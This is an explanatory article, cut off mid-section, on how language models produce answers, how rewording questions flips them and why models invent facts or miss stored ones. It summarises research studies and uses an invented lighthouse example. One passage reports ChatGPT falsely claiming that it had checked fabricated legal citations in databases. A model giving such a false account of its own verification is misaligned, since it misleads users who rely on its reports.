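# How the wording of a question shapes a language model's answer, and why a fluent answer may be invented

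## How does asking a language model differ from searching the web?

A language model is a computer program that takes text and computes how probable each possible next word is. By adding one word after another, it can continue almost any text, and if the text is a question, the continuation is usually an answer. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all run on such models. The text a user types in is called the prompt. Many people now use prompts to look up things they used to find with a search engine, such as a date, a dosage or the author of a book. Because both tools take a line of words and return something to read, people bring habits from search to language models, including choosing their words with some care and assuming that whatever comes back is written down somewhere.

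### One question, followed through both

A search engine does most of its work long before anyone types a question. Google's guide for website owners describes three stages. First, programs called crawlers follow links from page to page and download what they find. Google then analyses each page, groups pages with similar content, picks one to represent the group and may store the result in its index, a large database that runs on thousands of computers. When a user types a query, such as "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?", Google searches the index for matching pages and ranks them by hundreds of factors, including the user's location and language. Darwin's name appears in the results because somebody wrote it on a page, and the user can see that page's title and address and open it, often to find an author and a date.

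Wording also affects web search results. Metzler, Tay and colleagues (2021) point out in *Rethinking Search*, a research proposal from Google, that a classical index treats words as strings of characters, without interpreting their meaning. A search for cars can therefore miss a page about automobiles unless the engine adds synonyms. Newer engines also store each page as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, so they can more often find pages that use different words from the query. With either method, the query has to match the words, or at least the meaning, of an existing page.

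*Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), follows the same question through a language model. The software first silently adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's prompt. It then splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; most common English words are one token. Each token becomes a list of numbers, perhaps 768 or 1,024 of them, that represents its meaning. A neural network processes these lists and computes a probability for every token that could come next. After this question, "Charles" should rank high. The software chooses one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Once "Charles" is in place, "Darwin" becomes very likely. The process repeats until the model generates a special token that marks the end of the response.

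No step in that loop involves opening a document. The software doesn't always choose the most probable token, and a setting called temperature controls how likely it is to choose a less probable one. Many current models also write text for themselves, called reasoning, before the final answer, and the answer's tokens then depend on that text as well as on the prompt.

Suppose an engineer named Hale designed the lighthouse in the town of Port Ansel, and a better-known architect, Moreau, designed the town hall. Nobody recorded who designed the boathouse. Suppose also, for simplicity, that each surname is a single token and that the answer begins with a surname.

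| Next token | "Who designed the Port Ansel lighthouse?" | "Who was the architect of the Port Ansel lighthouse?" | "Who designed the Port Ansel boathouse?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hale | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Moreau | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Lindqvist | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Okafor | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| "I" (as in "I don't know") | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| All other tokens together | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.80 |

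If the software always takes the most probable token, the question with "designed" gets the right answer and the question with "architect" gets "Moreau", though both ask for the same thing. The text this model was trained on mentions architects in Port Ansel mostly alongside Moreau's name, so the word "architect" makes "Moreau" more likely. Researchers have measured how often real models change their answers in this way. If the software instead draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, even the "designed" question will produce "Moreau" in about 31 runs out of 100.

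The boathouse column is more troubling. The probabilities must add up to 1 whatever the question, so some token always ranks highest, here "Hale" with 6 percent (assuming the 0.80 is spread thinly over thousands of other tokens). On the screen, this "Hale" looks exactly like the well-supported one. The next pass through the network takes "Hale" as given, and the model can then add a first name, a year and a remark about the slate roof. An admission of ignorance is selected token by token in the same way. Training can make it more probable, but nothing in the loop inserts it when the other candidates are weak. The probabilities measure how likely a word is to come next in a text, not how likely the statement is to be true.

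### Where the probabilities come from

Developers set the network's numbers in two broad phases. In pretraining, they feed it enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, and have it predict each token from the ones before. CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from a Georgetown University research centre, describes this as guessing, checking and updating. The model assigns probabilities to the words that might follow "Mary had a little", the software compares them with the actual next word, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make "lamb" more likely next time. The model absorbs facts as a by-product, because it cannot predict the name of the actress who played Rose in *Titanic* very well unless its numbers somehow reflect that it was Kate Winslet.

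After pretraining alone, a language model continues text, which is not always what the user wants. Jurafsky and Martin describe an early model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and responded with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Post-training turns such a model into an assistant. Developers train it on many thousands of instructions with suitable responses, then on pairs of responses in which people or other models preferred one, and then on math or logic problems where a program can check the result. The preference pairs are surprisingly crude. In one pair that Jurafsky and Martin adapt from a public dataset, the rejected response to a question about what malaria is reads "I don't know what malaria is." In another, about whether ketchup counts as a smoothie, the preferred response is false.

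Researchers call an answer "closed-book" when the model gives it from its training, without looking anything up. The prompt only gives the model text to continue; it doesn't change the network. The model therefore has no information about events that happened after the developers collected the training text, unless the user mentions them.

A search-connected assistant is a model that runs searches, reads the results and writes an answer from them. This takes only a small technical change. Developers add actions such as "search" to what the model can generate, and other software carries them out. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an example in which a model was asked what device, other than the Apple Remote, could control the program the remote was made for. The model searched for "Apple Remote" and got back the program's name, Front Row. It then searched for "Front Row" and got a message that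 no such entry existed, along with a few similar titles. Finally, it searched for "Front Row (software)" and arrived at the keyboard's function keys. The search tool received only short queries written by the model, not the question as the user had phrased it. The first query reused two of the user's words. The message about the missing entry also went to the model.

### What counts as fabrication

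A fabrication is specific content that the model made up and stated as fact. Researchers usually use the word "hallucination", often with a broader meaning. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy*, applies it to plausible outputs that contain "fabricated or inaccurate information", which covers nearly every kind of factual error. Shao opens with an example from February 2025, when a Google AI Overview, a generated summary above the search results, presented an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. The system repeated a false claim that a person had written, so this was not a fabrication as defined here.

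If Port Ansel replaced Hale's lighthouse last year and the model still describes the old one, the answer is outdated. If a popular guidebook wrongly credits Moreau and a hundred websites copied the mistake, a model that names Moreau is repeating a common error. If the model names a designer for the boathouse, it has fabricated one, even if the name happens to be right. When someone checks these answers, a recent page will expose the outdated one, but a quick search may well confirm the common error. There is no page to find for the fabricated designer, though failing to find one proves little by itself.

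In 2023 an American court fined two lawyers for citing judicial opinions that ChatGPT had invented, complete with quotations. Magnus (2025) recounts in *On trusting chatbots* that one of the lawyers had asked the chatbot whether the cases were real, and the reply stated that it had double-checked them in legal databases. ChatGPT had no access to any such database, and it generated the reassurance the same way it had generated the citations.

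### How far the comparison with search holds

Asking a language model resembles searching the web in that the words of the query select what comes back, and poorly chosen words can miss material that is there. François Chollet, the creator of the Keras machine-learning library, develops this comparison in *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* (2023). He likens a model to a database that holds facts and also, perhaps primarily, millions of small programs, meaning transformations that the network learned in training. A prompt is a query into this database. In "rewrite the following poem in the style of Shakespeare", the words "rewrite this in the style of" act as the key that locates a program, and Shakespeare and the poem are its inputs. A prompt that begins "Lyrically rephrase this text" retrieves a program that behaves almost, but not quite, the same. Finding a good prompt therefore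 means trying variations, much as one tries different keywords in Google.

Unlike an ordinary database, Chollet's store has no separate entries, which helps explain invented answers. Its contents lie on a continuous surface, and a query can land between the points that training put there. The result may be a sensible generalisation, which is why a model can rewrite a poem that wasn't in its training data, or it may be a hallucination. On this picture, the boathouse question lands between the points for the lighthouse and the town hall, and the model names a designer anyway.

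Chollet offers this only as a mental model, and it fits tasks like rewriting better than questions of fact, where there is one right answer and the "program" matters little. He also argues that a model which really understood its users would not need such a search, because "rewrite" and "rephrase" convey the same request. That conclusion seems hasty, since people also answer survey questions differently when they are reworded, and we don't conclude that those people misunderstood the questions.

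A web search returns pages, whereas a closed-book model returns an answer with no author, date or address that might make a reader hesitate. Asking the model for a source doesn't fix this, because it generates the citation the same way it generates the claim; genuine citation, as Magnus observes, involves consulting sources. A closed-book model also has no equivalent of "no results found". Search engines now often return loosely related pages when a query has no good match, but someone who asks about the boathouse and gets ten pages about the lighthouse can see from the titles that the search has failed.

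### The dispute over direct answers

Researchers were debating whether direct answers should replace the list of pages before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Metzler and colleagues argued that a ranked list leaves readers to work out the answer themselves, when they would rather consult an expert. The language models of 2021 could write prose like an expert's, but the researchers called them "dilettantes" because they absorb claims from text without recording which document each came from, and so cannot justify what they write. Metzler and colleagues proposed replacing the index with a single model trained on the whole collection, which would learn the connections between words and documents as well as those between words. Given a question about the health benefits and risks of red wine, a search engine returns relevant documents, and an ordinary language model returns a coherent paragraph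 with no sign of how authoritative or complete it is. The researchers wanted the paragraph to include references to its sources. They listed hallucination among the problems still to solve, along with adding new documents to a trained model and removing deleted ones.

In *Situating Search*, Shah and Bender (2022) raised two objections to using language models for search. The first was that a language model manipulates the form of language without access to its meaning, so expecting it to reason is a category error. This objection is much weaker now that developers train models specifically on problems that take several steps of reasoning, and the models solve new ones. The second objection concerned what people do when they search, and it does not depend on how capable the model is. Shah and Bender accept that a direct answer suits simple lookup, but much searching involves comparing sources.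 For example, a tenant who asks who can help prevent an eviction needs to see the range of government offices, charities and predatory firms in order to tell them apart, and a single synthesised answer hides that range.

Shah and Bender's best example is the query "What is the number of a 24-hour advice nurse?" In the United States, the right number depends on the caller's insurance plan or hospital, and the caller may not know that. A librarian would ask which plan or hospital the caller uses, and a page of links would at least show the providers' names. Shah and Bender predicted that a language model would produce digits that look like a phone number, possibly one that appears in no source, without saying whom the service is for. According to the University of Washington, the example came from a call in which Bender and a friend waited on hold for a long time to reach a nurse who could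 not help because the friend was on the wrong plan. Models may have improved since, but Jurafsky and Martin still list models' tendency not to ask clarifying questions as a weakness.

Shah and Bender also worried that a single answer sounds final. Their evidence for this came from an ordinary search engine. In 2021 Google answered a query about the ugliest language in India with a highlighted snippet that named Kannada, which some 40 million people speak. The snippet came from a web page, so a visible source does not prevent a search engine from giving a straight answer to a question that should not have one.

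Search-connected assistants built since then are more conservative than the design Metzler and colleagues proposed. They keep the search index and run the model on top of it, so they can link to pages that exist. Shah and Bender complained that nothing in the proposed design guarantees that the generated text matches the page it cites. That complaint still applies, because the model still writes its answer one token at a time, continuing a text that includes the retrieved pages.

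## How much does rewording a question change the answer?

In the Port Ansel example, changing "Who designed" to "Who was the architect of" turned a right answer into a wrong one. Researchers call this tendency prompt sensitivity. A rewording asks for exactly the same thing in other words, and a flip is a change from a right answer to a wrong one, or the reverse, when a question is reworded. Estimates of how often real models flip vary widely, partly because models differ and partly because researchers have counted different things and marked the answers differently.

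The problem is older than chatbots. Around 2020, researchers often tested what a language model knew by having it fill in a blank. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2020) pointed out that a model might do better with "Obama worked as a ___" than with "Obama is a ___ by profession". They used an automatic search to find better phrasings and combined them, which raised the share of facts a model completed correctly from 31.1 to 39.6 percent without teaching it anything new. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) found that models of that period often gave different answers to paraphrases of the same factual query. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts. In the most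 extreme case, the share of questions answered correctly changed by 76 percentage points.

People looking something up usually type a question and read the text that comes back, rather than filling in blanks or experimenting with formatting. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of use in *Same Question, Different Answers*, looking at individual questions as well as average scores.

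### Stable scores, unstable answers

Rewording questions can change individual answers without changing a model's overall accuracy. Suppose a model correctly answers 40 of 100 questions about Port Ansel, and also gets 40 right when the same questions are reworded. If only 34 questions are in both groups of 40, then rewording made six of the original 40 right answers (15 percent) wrong and six wrong answers right. The gains and losses cancel out in the accuracy score, but for a user with a single question, the wording can still determine whether the answer is right.

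Faghih and colleagues found this pattern in 13 models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and nine smaller open models from the Llama and Qwen families. The newest came out in spring 2025. The questions came from four benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions: 1,129 short factual questions from SimpleQA, 511 questions aimed at popular misconceptions from TruthfulQA, 989 school-level maths word problems from GSM8K, and 152 harder maths problems from MATH-500.

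GPT-4.1-mini wrote several rewordings of each question, following hints such as "reorder the clauses", "substitute safe synonyms" or "sound more polite". A program discarded any version that shared 80 percent or more of its words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether each remaining version asked for the same thing as the original, and a separate model checked that the two implied each other. To test the whole procedure, five people compared about 1,250 pairs of questions. They agreed with the software on 92 to 98 percent of the pairs, depending on the benchmark.

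The software always selected the tested models' most probable next token, so random sampling could not change the answers. Four of the tested models then graded each answer to a factual question as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Using tested models as graders is a slight weakness. A label was kept only if at least three of the four agreed.

The researchers computed accuracy on the original wording, as an average over all wordings, and by majority vote, where a question counts as right if "correct" is its most common label. The mismatch rate is the share of questions whose original label differs from the majority label. The SimpleQA results for three of the OpenAI models are as follows.

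| Measure (percent) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original wording | 9.1 | 19.8 | 38.3 |
| Accuracy, average over wordings | 7.1 | 17.4 | 37.4 |
| Accuracy, majority vote | 6.8 | 16.3 | 38.4 |
| Mismatch rate | 21.8 | 19.1 | 13.9 |
| Questions with conflicting labels | 39.8 | 33.8 | 29.7 |
| Right answers lost in the majority vote | 41.5 | 31.9 | 11.3 |
| Right on at least one wording | 14.8 | 31.0 | 49.2 |
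| Right on all wordings | 2.1 | 7.6 | 25.0 |

GPT-4.1's accuracy hardly changes, from 38.3 to 38.4 percent, yet about 14 percent of its labels change. Estimating from the published percentages, GPT-4.1 was right at first but not in the majority vote on about 45 of the 1,040 questions compared. The reverse happened on about 46, so the score rose by one question. Together, these changes affect about 9 percent of the questions. On the remaining 5 percent, the label moved between a wrong answer and an abstention, meaning that the model declined to answer or said it didn't know. These aren't flips in the strict sense, but the difference between "I don't know" and a false name matters to the user.

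The distinction matters more for weaker models. In the paper's most striking case, a small Qwen model shows no change in majority-vote accuracy on TruthfulQA but has a mismatch rate of 23 percent. About half of those mismatches are changes between wrong answers and abstentions.

Conflicting labels are more common than mismatches because one version with a different label is enough to create a conflict. They affect about 30 percent of the question sets for GPT-4.1. (A more detailed breakdown in the same paper gives about 39 percent, possibly because it includes the original wording in the set.) The last two rows of the table show that GPT-4.1 answered a quarter of the questions correctly under every wording and about half correctly under at least one, so for about a quarter of the questions, whether it answered correctly depended on the wording.

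Faghih and colleagues treat a right answer on at least one wording as a sign that the model has the knowledge but doesn't reliably produce it, since a lucky guess is unlikely when the answer could be any name or date. The next section examines whether that inference holds. The gap between being right on at least one wording and being right on all of them is also an imperfect measure of sensitivity, because it widens as wordings are added, even if the model is no more erratic. Each extra wording gives the model another chance to be right once and another chance to fail once.

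### How good were the rewordings?

A flip only counts against the model if the two questions ask the same thing. On SimpleQA, the human judges disagreed with the software on about 3 percent of pairs. GSM8K questions had more than eight rewordings each on average, and if SimpleQA questions had eight, roughly one set in five would contain at least one faulty rewording (1 − 0.97⁸ ≈ 0.22). A faulty rewording doesn't always change the answer, but faulty rewordings probably caused some of the conflicting labels. The mismatch rate is more trustworthy, because one faulty rewording among eight can rarely change the majority answer.

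On the GSM8K maths questions, average accuracy fell for all 13 models, usually by 4 to 6 points, and the majority vote recovered most of the loss. Faulty rewordings scattered through the set would produce both results, and human judges had disagreed with the software on 7.6 percent of the GSM8K pairs. In a stricter run, Faghih and colleagues kept only rewordings that GPT-5 also accepted. The mismatch rate on GSM8K dropped from 3.1 to 2.0 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7 to 1.4 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. The pattern survived the stricter check, as the researchers conclude, but a third to a half of the apparent instability in the strongest models disappeared. They did not report the same test for SimpleQA, where the human judges had found fewer faults.

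A model may also do worse after rewording because it saw the original wording in training, since benchmark questions circulate on the web. Such familiarity would produce losses and very few gains. GPT-4.1's gains and losses on SimpleQA were equal, so familiarity cannot be the main cause there, but it may well contribute to the one-sided drop on GSM8K.

### Which models and questions are most sensitive

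The OpenAI models in the table improve clearly from one to the next. GPT-3.5 lost more than four in ten of its right answers on SimpleQA, while GPT-4.1 lost about one in nine. GPT-4o lost some of its right answers because it abstained more often, with its abstention rate rising from 56 to 66 percent in the majority vote. Losses also vary by subject. GPT-4.1 lost 5.8 percent of its right answers on TruthfulQA and 1.9 percent on GSM8K, where it gets nearly everything right.

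Faghih and colleagues also ran six Qwen 3 models with and without reasoning. Averaged over the four benchmarks, larger models were more consistent, and reasoning helped. But on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, four of the six models had a higher mismatch rate with reasoning on, and the largest model's rate rose from 15.0 to 20.5 percent. These models get 5 percent of SimpleQA or less right, so most of the changes must be between inventing an answer and declining to give one. Reasoning can correct a calculation error, but it has no obvious way to supply a date the model never learned.

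Hard questions seem to be more sensitive in general. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) tested models on eight presentations of each multiple-choice question and found that every model changed its choice more often on hard questions than on easy ones. For a model called Jev, the rate rose from about 30 percent on easy questions to just over 60 percent on hard ones. This fits the account of next-token probabilities in the previous section. When "Hale" leads "Moreau" by 46 percent to 31, a small change in wording can reverse the order, whereas a fact that appears in thousands of documents would have too large a lead for a synonym to overturn.

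Even the order of two names in a question can change a model's answer. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) had ten open models compare pairs of things by size, with questions such as "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Nile?", and asked each question in both orders. They also measured the effect of other surface cues, such as how famous each river is. Order had the strongest effect in every model. One of the smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, was about twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model favoured. The models often chose wrongly even when their own estimates of the two sizes, which the researchers had asked for separately, implied the right answer. The largest models in the test, with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), relied more on those estimates, and so did all the models when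 they wrote out their reasoning first. Commercial models are probably larger still, so the effect may be weaker in them.

### Does the scoring exaggerate the problem?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the sensitivity in earlier reports came from how the answers were scored. They tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks. For each benchmark, they kept the questions the same and varied the text around them using 12 templates. This text tells the model how to answer and whether the options are labelled with letters or numbers.

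In many older tests, a program marks the answers by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options or by searching the model's text for a fixed pattern. If the pattern is "B" and a new template leads the model to write "the second one", a person would accept the answer, but the program records an error. The change in the score then looks like a change in the model's answer.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy under mechanical marking ranged from 25 to 90 percent, depending on the prompt template. Hua and colleagues then had another model judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. The standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across templates fell from 28 percentage points to half a point, and the rankings of the four open models, which had varied widely between templates, became nearly constant. On the MATH benchmark, however,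 mechanical marking with a program that recognises equivalent formulas gave results about as stable as the model judge's.

This criticism applies to much of the early work. The Gemma 2 results show that marking alone can produce swings like the 76 points Sclar and colleagues reported, although that doesn't prove it produced theirs. Fill-in-the-blank tests have a milder version of the problem, because a program that checks for one particular word will reject a good synonym.

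The marking errors that Hua and colleagues describe do not explain the flips on SimpleQA, because Faghih and colleagues reworded the questions themselves, let the models answer freely and had the markers judge meaning. Other marking errors could still add some false changes.

The stable scores in *Flaw or Artifact?* are also averages, like those that hid the twelve flips in the Port Ansel example. In the paper's check on individual questions, people marked the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates, using one model for each benchmark. The verdict varied on 27 percent of the questions. The figure was 12 percent for GPT-4.1-mini on SimpleQA and 48 percent for Gemma 2 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. Hua and colleagues present the other 73 percent as evidence that templates have little effect. That seems generous when only the template changed,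 although one differing verdict in twelve is enough to count a question as unstable.

In *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, Alkaeed (2026) tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three models adapted to medicine on reworded questions from MedMCQA, a large collection of medical multiple-choice questions. The paper reports that accuracy fell from 98–99 percent to 94–95 percent when the sentence structure changed. But those percentages match the paper's "response rate", which it defines as the share of valid responses, and a valid response can be wrong. Alkaeed also used only 100 questions per condition, and at least one of the supposed synonyms changes the meaning by replacing "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope". These results give little support to the paper's warning that models which respond this way to rephrasing are unsafe for clinical use, though the warning may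 be justified.

### Would the answer have changed anyway?

If the software always picks the most probable token, an identically worded question should get the same answer each time, so any change after a rewording is due to the rewording. Faghih and colleagues relied on this and did not repeat the original questions as a check. Hosted models can still vary a little at that setting, so a few of the mismatches they found may be noise. Everyday chatbots pose a larger difficulty because they usually pick tokens with some randomness, so their answers change between runs even when the wording stays the same.

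In the previous section's invented figures, when the software draws at random, the model correctly names Hale 46 percent of the time if the question says "designed" and 29 percent of the time if it says "architect". Someone who asks the "designed" version twice will get one right and one wrong answer in about 50 percent of cases (2 × 0.46 × 0.54). Someone who asks each version once will do so in about 48 percent (0.46 × 0.71 + 0.54 × 0.29). Using "architect" lowers accuracy by 17 points, but switching between the two wordings produces no more flips than asking the "designed" version again. With random draws, a flip rate means very little until one knows how often the answer changes when the wording stays the same.

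Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about studies of bias in *Compared to What?*. They took 919 patient cases from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and tested DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025. The model changed its answer in 14.9 percent of cases when they swapped the patient's gender, and in 14.1 percent when they left the gender alone and reworded one sentence. The difference is too small to distinguish from chance, so the first result gives no reason to think that the model is especially sensitive to gender. When they applied the same kind of control to an earlier study of how patients' gender and writing style affect medical advice, most of the apparent effects disappeared, and only 5 of 120 tests remained statistically significant.

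The control is the best evidence on rewording in medical questions. Altering one sentence in a long case changed 14.1 percent of answers, though a change can replace one wrong option with another. It is less clear how many of those answers would have changed without any edit. Yang and colleagues agree that a claimed effect should exceed the variation between runs of an unchanged prompt, but they report that comparison for a different set of cases. They also recommend comparing the probabilities a model assigns to each option instead of counting changed answers. If rewording lowers the probability of "yes" from 95 to 85 percent, the wording has had a real effect, but a count misses it because the answer is still "yes".

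The closest evidence for the models of 2026 comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test that combines repetition with small changes to the question. It has 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants, those five averaged 85.8 percent, and the weakest of the twelve models charted scored 18.6 percent.

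Random error may explain most of the drop from about 97 to 86 percent. A model that fails at random 3 percent of the time will get four answers in a row right about 89 percent of the time (0.97⁴), whether or not anyone changes the question. The variants may also change the objects or the layout as well as the words, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Kelly and colleagues kept only starting prompts on which at least one of five models had failed, and 73 percent of the wrong answers involved reading an image. Their results show that the best current models still make occasional mistakes on easy tasks, but they do not give a flip rate for reworded questions of fact. The available figures, such as GPT-4.1's 9 percent on SimpleQA, are for models that were at least a year and a half old by December 2026.

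People also sometimes change their answers when a question is reworded. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compares human and model answers to questions about values, where there is no correct answer to retrieve. People gave the same answer to different phrasings about 85 percent of the time. Of the nine models, one did so about 90 percent of the time and the other eight did so every time.

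## Why can a model fail to produce a fact it has stored?

When a model answers a question correctly under one wording but not under another, Faghih and colleagues assume that it has stored the fact. Checking this assumption requires a way to tell whether a model has stored a fact other than asking for it and marking the answer. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a method. In the title, empty shelves are facts that a model never stored, and lost keys are facts that it stored but does not produce when asked.

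### Testing storage and recall separately

The researchers took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which is probably in every large model's training text, and had a Gemini model write ten questions about each. One example is that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. The band comes before the club in the source text.

Two of the ten questions test encoding, which is whether the model has stored the fact. In one, the model gets the Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the words "the Boardwalk", and has to continue it. In the other, it gets the same passage with the unfinished sentence replaced by a question about the club. Both resemble the context in which the fact appeared in training.

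Four more questions test recall without the passage. Two direct questions name Oasis and ask for the club, and two reverse questions name the club and ask for the band. In each pair, one question keeps the source's phrasing and the other is worded as a person would type it. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of these.

Each model answered every question eight times, with some randomness. If g(q) is the share of right answers to question q, leaving out the few that the grader could not mark as right or wrong, the definitions are:

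- A model *encodes* a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of the two encoding questions.
- A model *knows* a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for all four recall questions.

Suppose a model completes the passage correctly and can say where Oasis first played, but names another Manchester band when asked who played their first gig at the Boardwalk. An ordinary test that included only the last question would record an error, and the model would seem never to have learned the fact. Calderon and colleagues would classify the fact as encoded but not known. They measured encoding without letting the model reason, so it couldn't pass by working out the club from other facts.

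### How large is the gap?

They tested 13 models and graded more than four million answers. The table gives the results for five of the models, as percentages of all facts.

| Model | Encoded | Known without reasoning | Known only with reasoning | Encoded but not known either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
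| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encode 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but without reasoning, GPT-5 fails to recall about a third of all facts and Gemini 3 Pro about a quarter. The two Gemma models, with 27 billion and 1 billion parameters, differ mainly in how much they store. As a model gets larger, it stores more facts, and a growing share of its remaining errors are failures of recall.

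The size of the gap between encoding and knowing depends partly on the definitions. A model counts as encoding a fact with only one success out of two, but it must succeed four times out of four to count as knowing it. GPT-5 answers both direct questions correctly for 82.9 percent of the facts it encodes and both reverse questions for 74 percent, but all four for only about 65 percent. GPT-5 will therefore fail about one time in six, not one time in three, when someone asks it a single direct question about an encoded fact.

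Some of what the encoding test counts as encoding may be good guessing, because the passages contain clues. A passage about a band formed in Glasgow in 1985, for example, gives a model more information than a question alone. Guessing can't explain a large part of the result, though, because Gemma 3 1B read the same passages and completed only 14 percent of the facts, and the researchers had screened out answers that were easy to guess.

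Faghih and colleagues were probably right that one correct answer to a hard-to-guess question is good evidence that the model has stored something relevant. Getting the question wrong under every wording is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the fact.

### Rare facts and reversed questions

Recall fails more often for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5 percent of the facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5 percent of those from the least visited fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled 84.6 percent of the stored popular facts but only 63.3 percent of the stored rare ones. For this model and these facts, gaps in storage explain only a small part of the difference in errors, although earlier researchers usually blamed such gaps for errors about rare facts.

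A model's failure to store a fact may explain more errors when the fact is more obscure than those on little-read Wikipedia pages. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) examines how well models recall scholarly references, and finds that recall improves with model size and with how well the training data covers the topic. Together, these two factors accounted for about 60 percent of the variation in recall across 16 models. The paper attributes invented references to models' limited capacity to store unevenly distributed knowledge.

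A model that can answer a question may still fail when the question is reversed. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It correctly named a parent 79 percent of the time, identifying Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer, for example. When they gave it the names of those parents and asked for the famous child, it answered correctly 33 percent of the time, even with ten tries per question.

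The researchers could not see GPT-4's training text, so they also ran a controlled experiment with invented people. They trained GPT-3 further on statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", with thirty paraphrases of each that kept the name and description in the same order. GPT-3 could supply the name from the description 96.7 percent of the time when the training text put the description first, but never when it put the name first. In the latter case, the correct name was no more probable than a random name from the set. Models could easily reverse a statement that was in the prompt, however. Berglund and colleagues concluded that a model trained on "A is B" does not automatically learn "B is A", and called this the reversal curse.

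Calderon and colleagues found a milder version of the reversal curse in newer models. GPT-5, for example, scored 82.9 percent on direct questions and 74 percent on reverse ones. When the questions were multiple choice, the disadvantage disappeared, and nine of the 13 models did better on the reverse questions. The researchers infer that the models have learned the association in both directions and can recognise the answer to a reverse question, but have trouble recalling it.

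The multiple-choice results show that the fact is in the model, but not that the reverse association is. When "Oasis" is among the options, a model that has only learned to go from Oasis to the Boardwalk can use the band's name to pick the right answer. GPT-5 may do fairly well on reverse questions simply because the web states many facts in both orders, which Berglund and colleagues had prevented in their experiment.

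A model may also not store each fact as a single thing. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) followed 230 simple facts through the training of the model OLMo 3, using six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. If all formats drew on one store, a fact the model could produce in one format should also have appeared in the other formats it had mastered. In 48 percent of the cases tested, it had not appeared by the expected point. In other models, they found small groups of parameters whose removal damaged a fact in one format but left it nearly intact in others. A model may therefore use partly different parameters to recognise an answer among four options than to produce it unaided.

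### Does it help to copy the source's wording?

Calderon and colleagues found no evidence that models answer more successfully when a question is phrased the way a likely source would phrase it. Such phrasing would seem to help if models recall facts best under conditions that resemble their training. For the bassist who formed the Scottish band Love and Money, for instance, the source-like question mentions "three former members of Friends Again", and the natural one mentions "the three guys from Friends Again". The researchers compared success rates on the two kinds of phrasing for 13 models, with and without reasoning, on four pairs of question types. After they corrected for the number of tests, none of the 104 tests showed a significant difference.

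This is compatible with the flips described in the previous section, because the tests compared overall success rates, in which gains on some questions cancel out losses on others. Calderon and colleagues also counted a question as correctly answered only if most of the eight answers were right, which hides smaller shifts in probability.

The result also does not prove that the average effect is zero. If only one of the 104 differences were real, the strict correction would detect it only if it were so large that chance would produce it less than once in 10,000 tries. By a rough calculation, a real difference of about three percentage points in one model's score could have gone unnoticed.

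Still, these tests show no sign that imitating an encyclopedia's style is worth much effort. A user who tries it will gain on some questions and lose on others, with no way of telling which. But both versions of the Love and Money question contain the same names, so the tests don't measure the effect of adding names or leaving them out. The passage in the encoding tests did help, but it included a paragraph of related facts as well as the source's style.

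The direction of the question mattered more than its style, and users can sometimes choose the direction. For example, someone who suspects that the answer to "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?" is Oasis can instead ask "Where did Oasis play their first gig?"

### Why equivalent questions get different probabilities

*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) gives a mathematical account of why two questions with the same meaning can affect a model differently. The invented Port Ansel lighthouse can illustrate this account.

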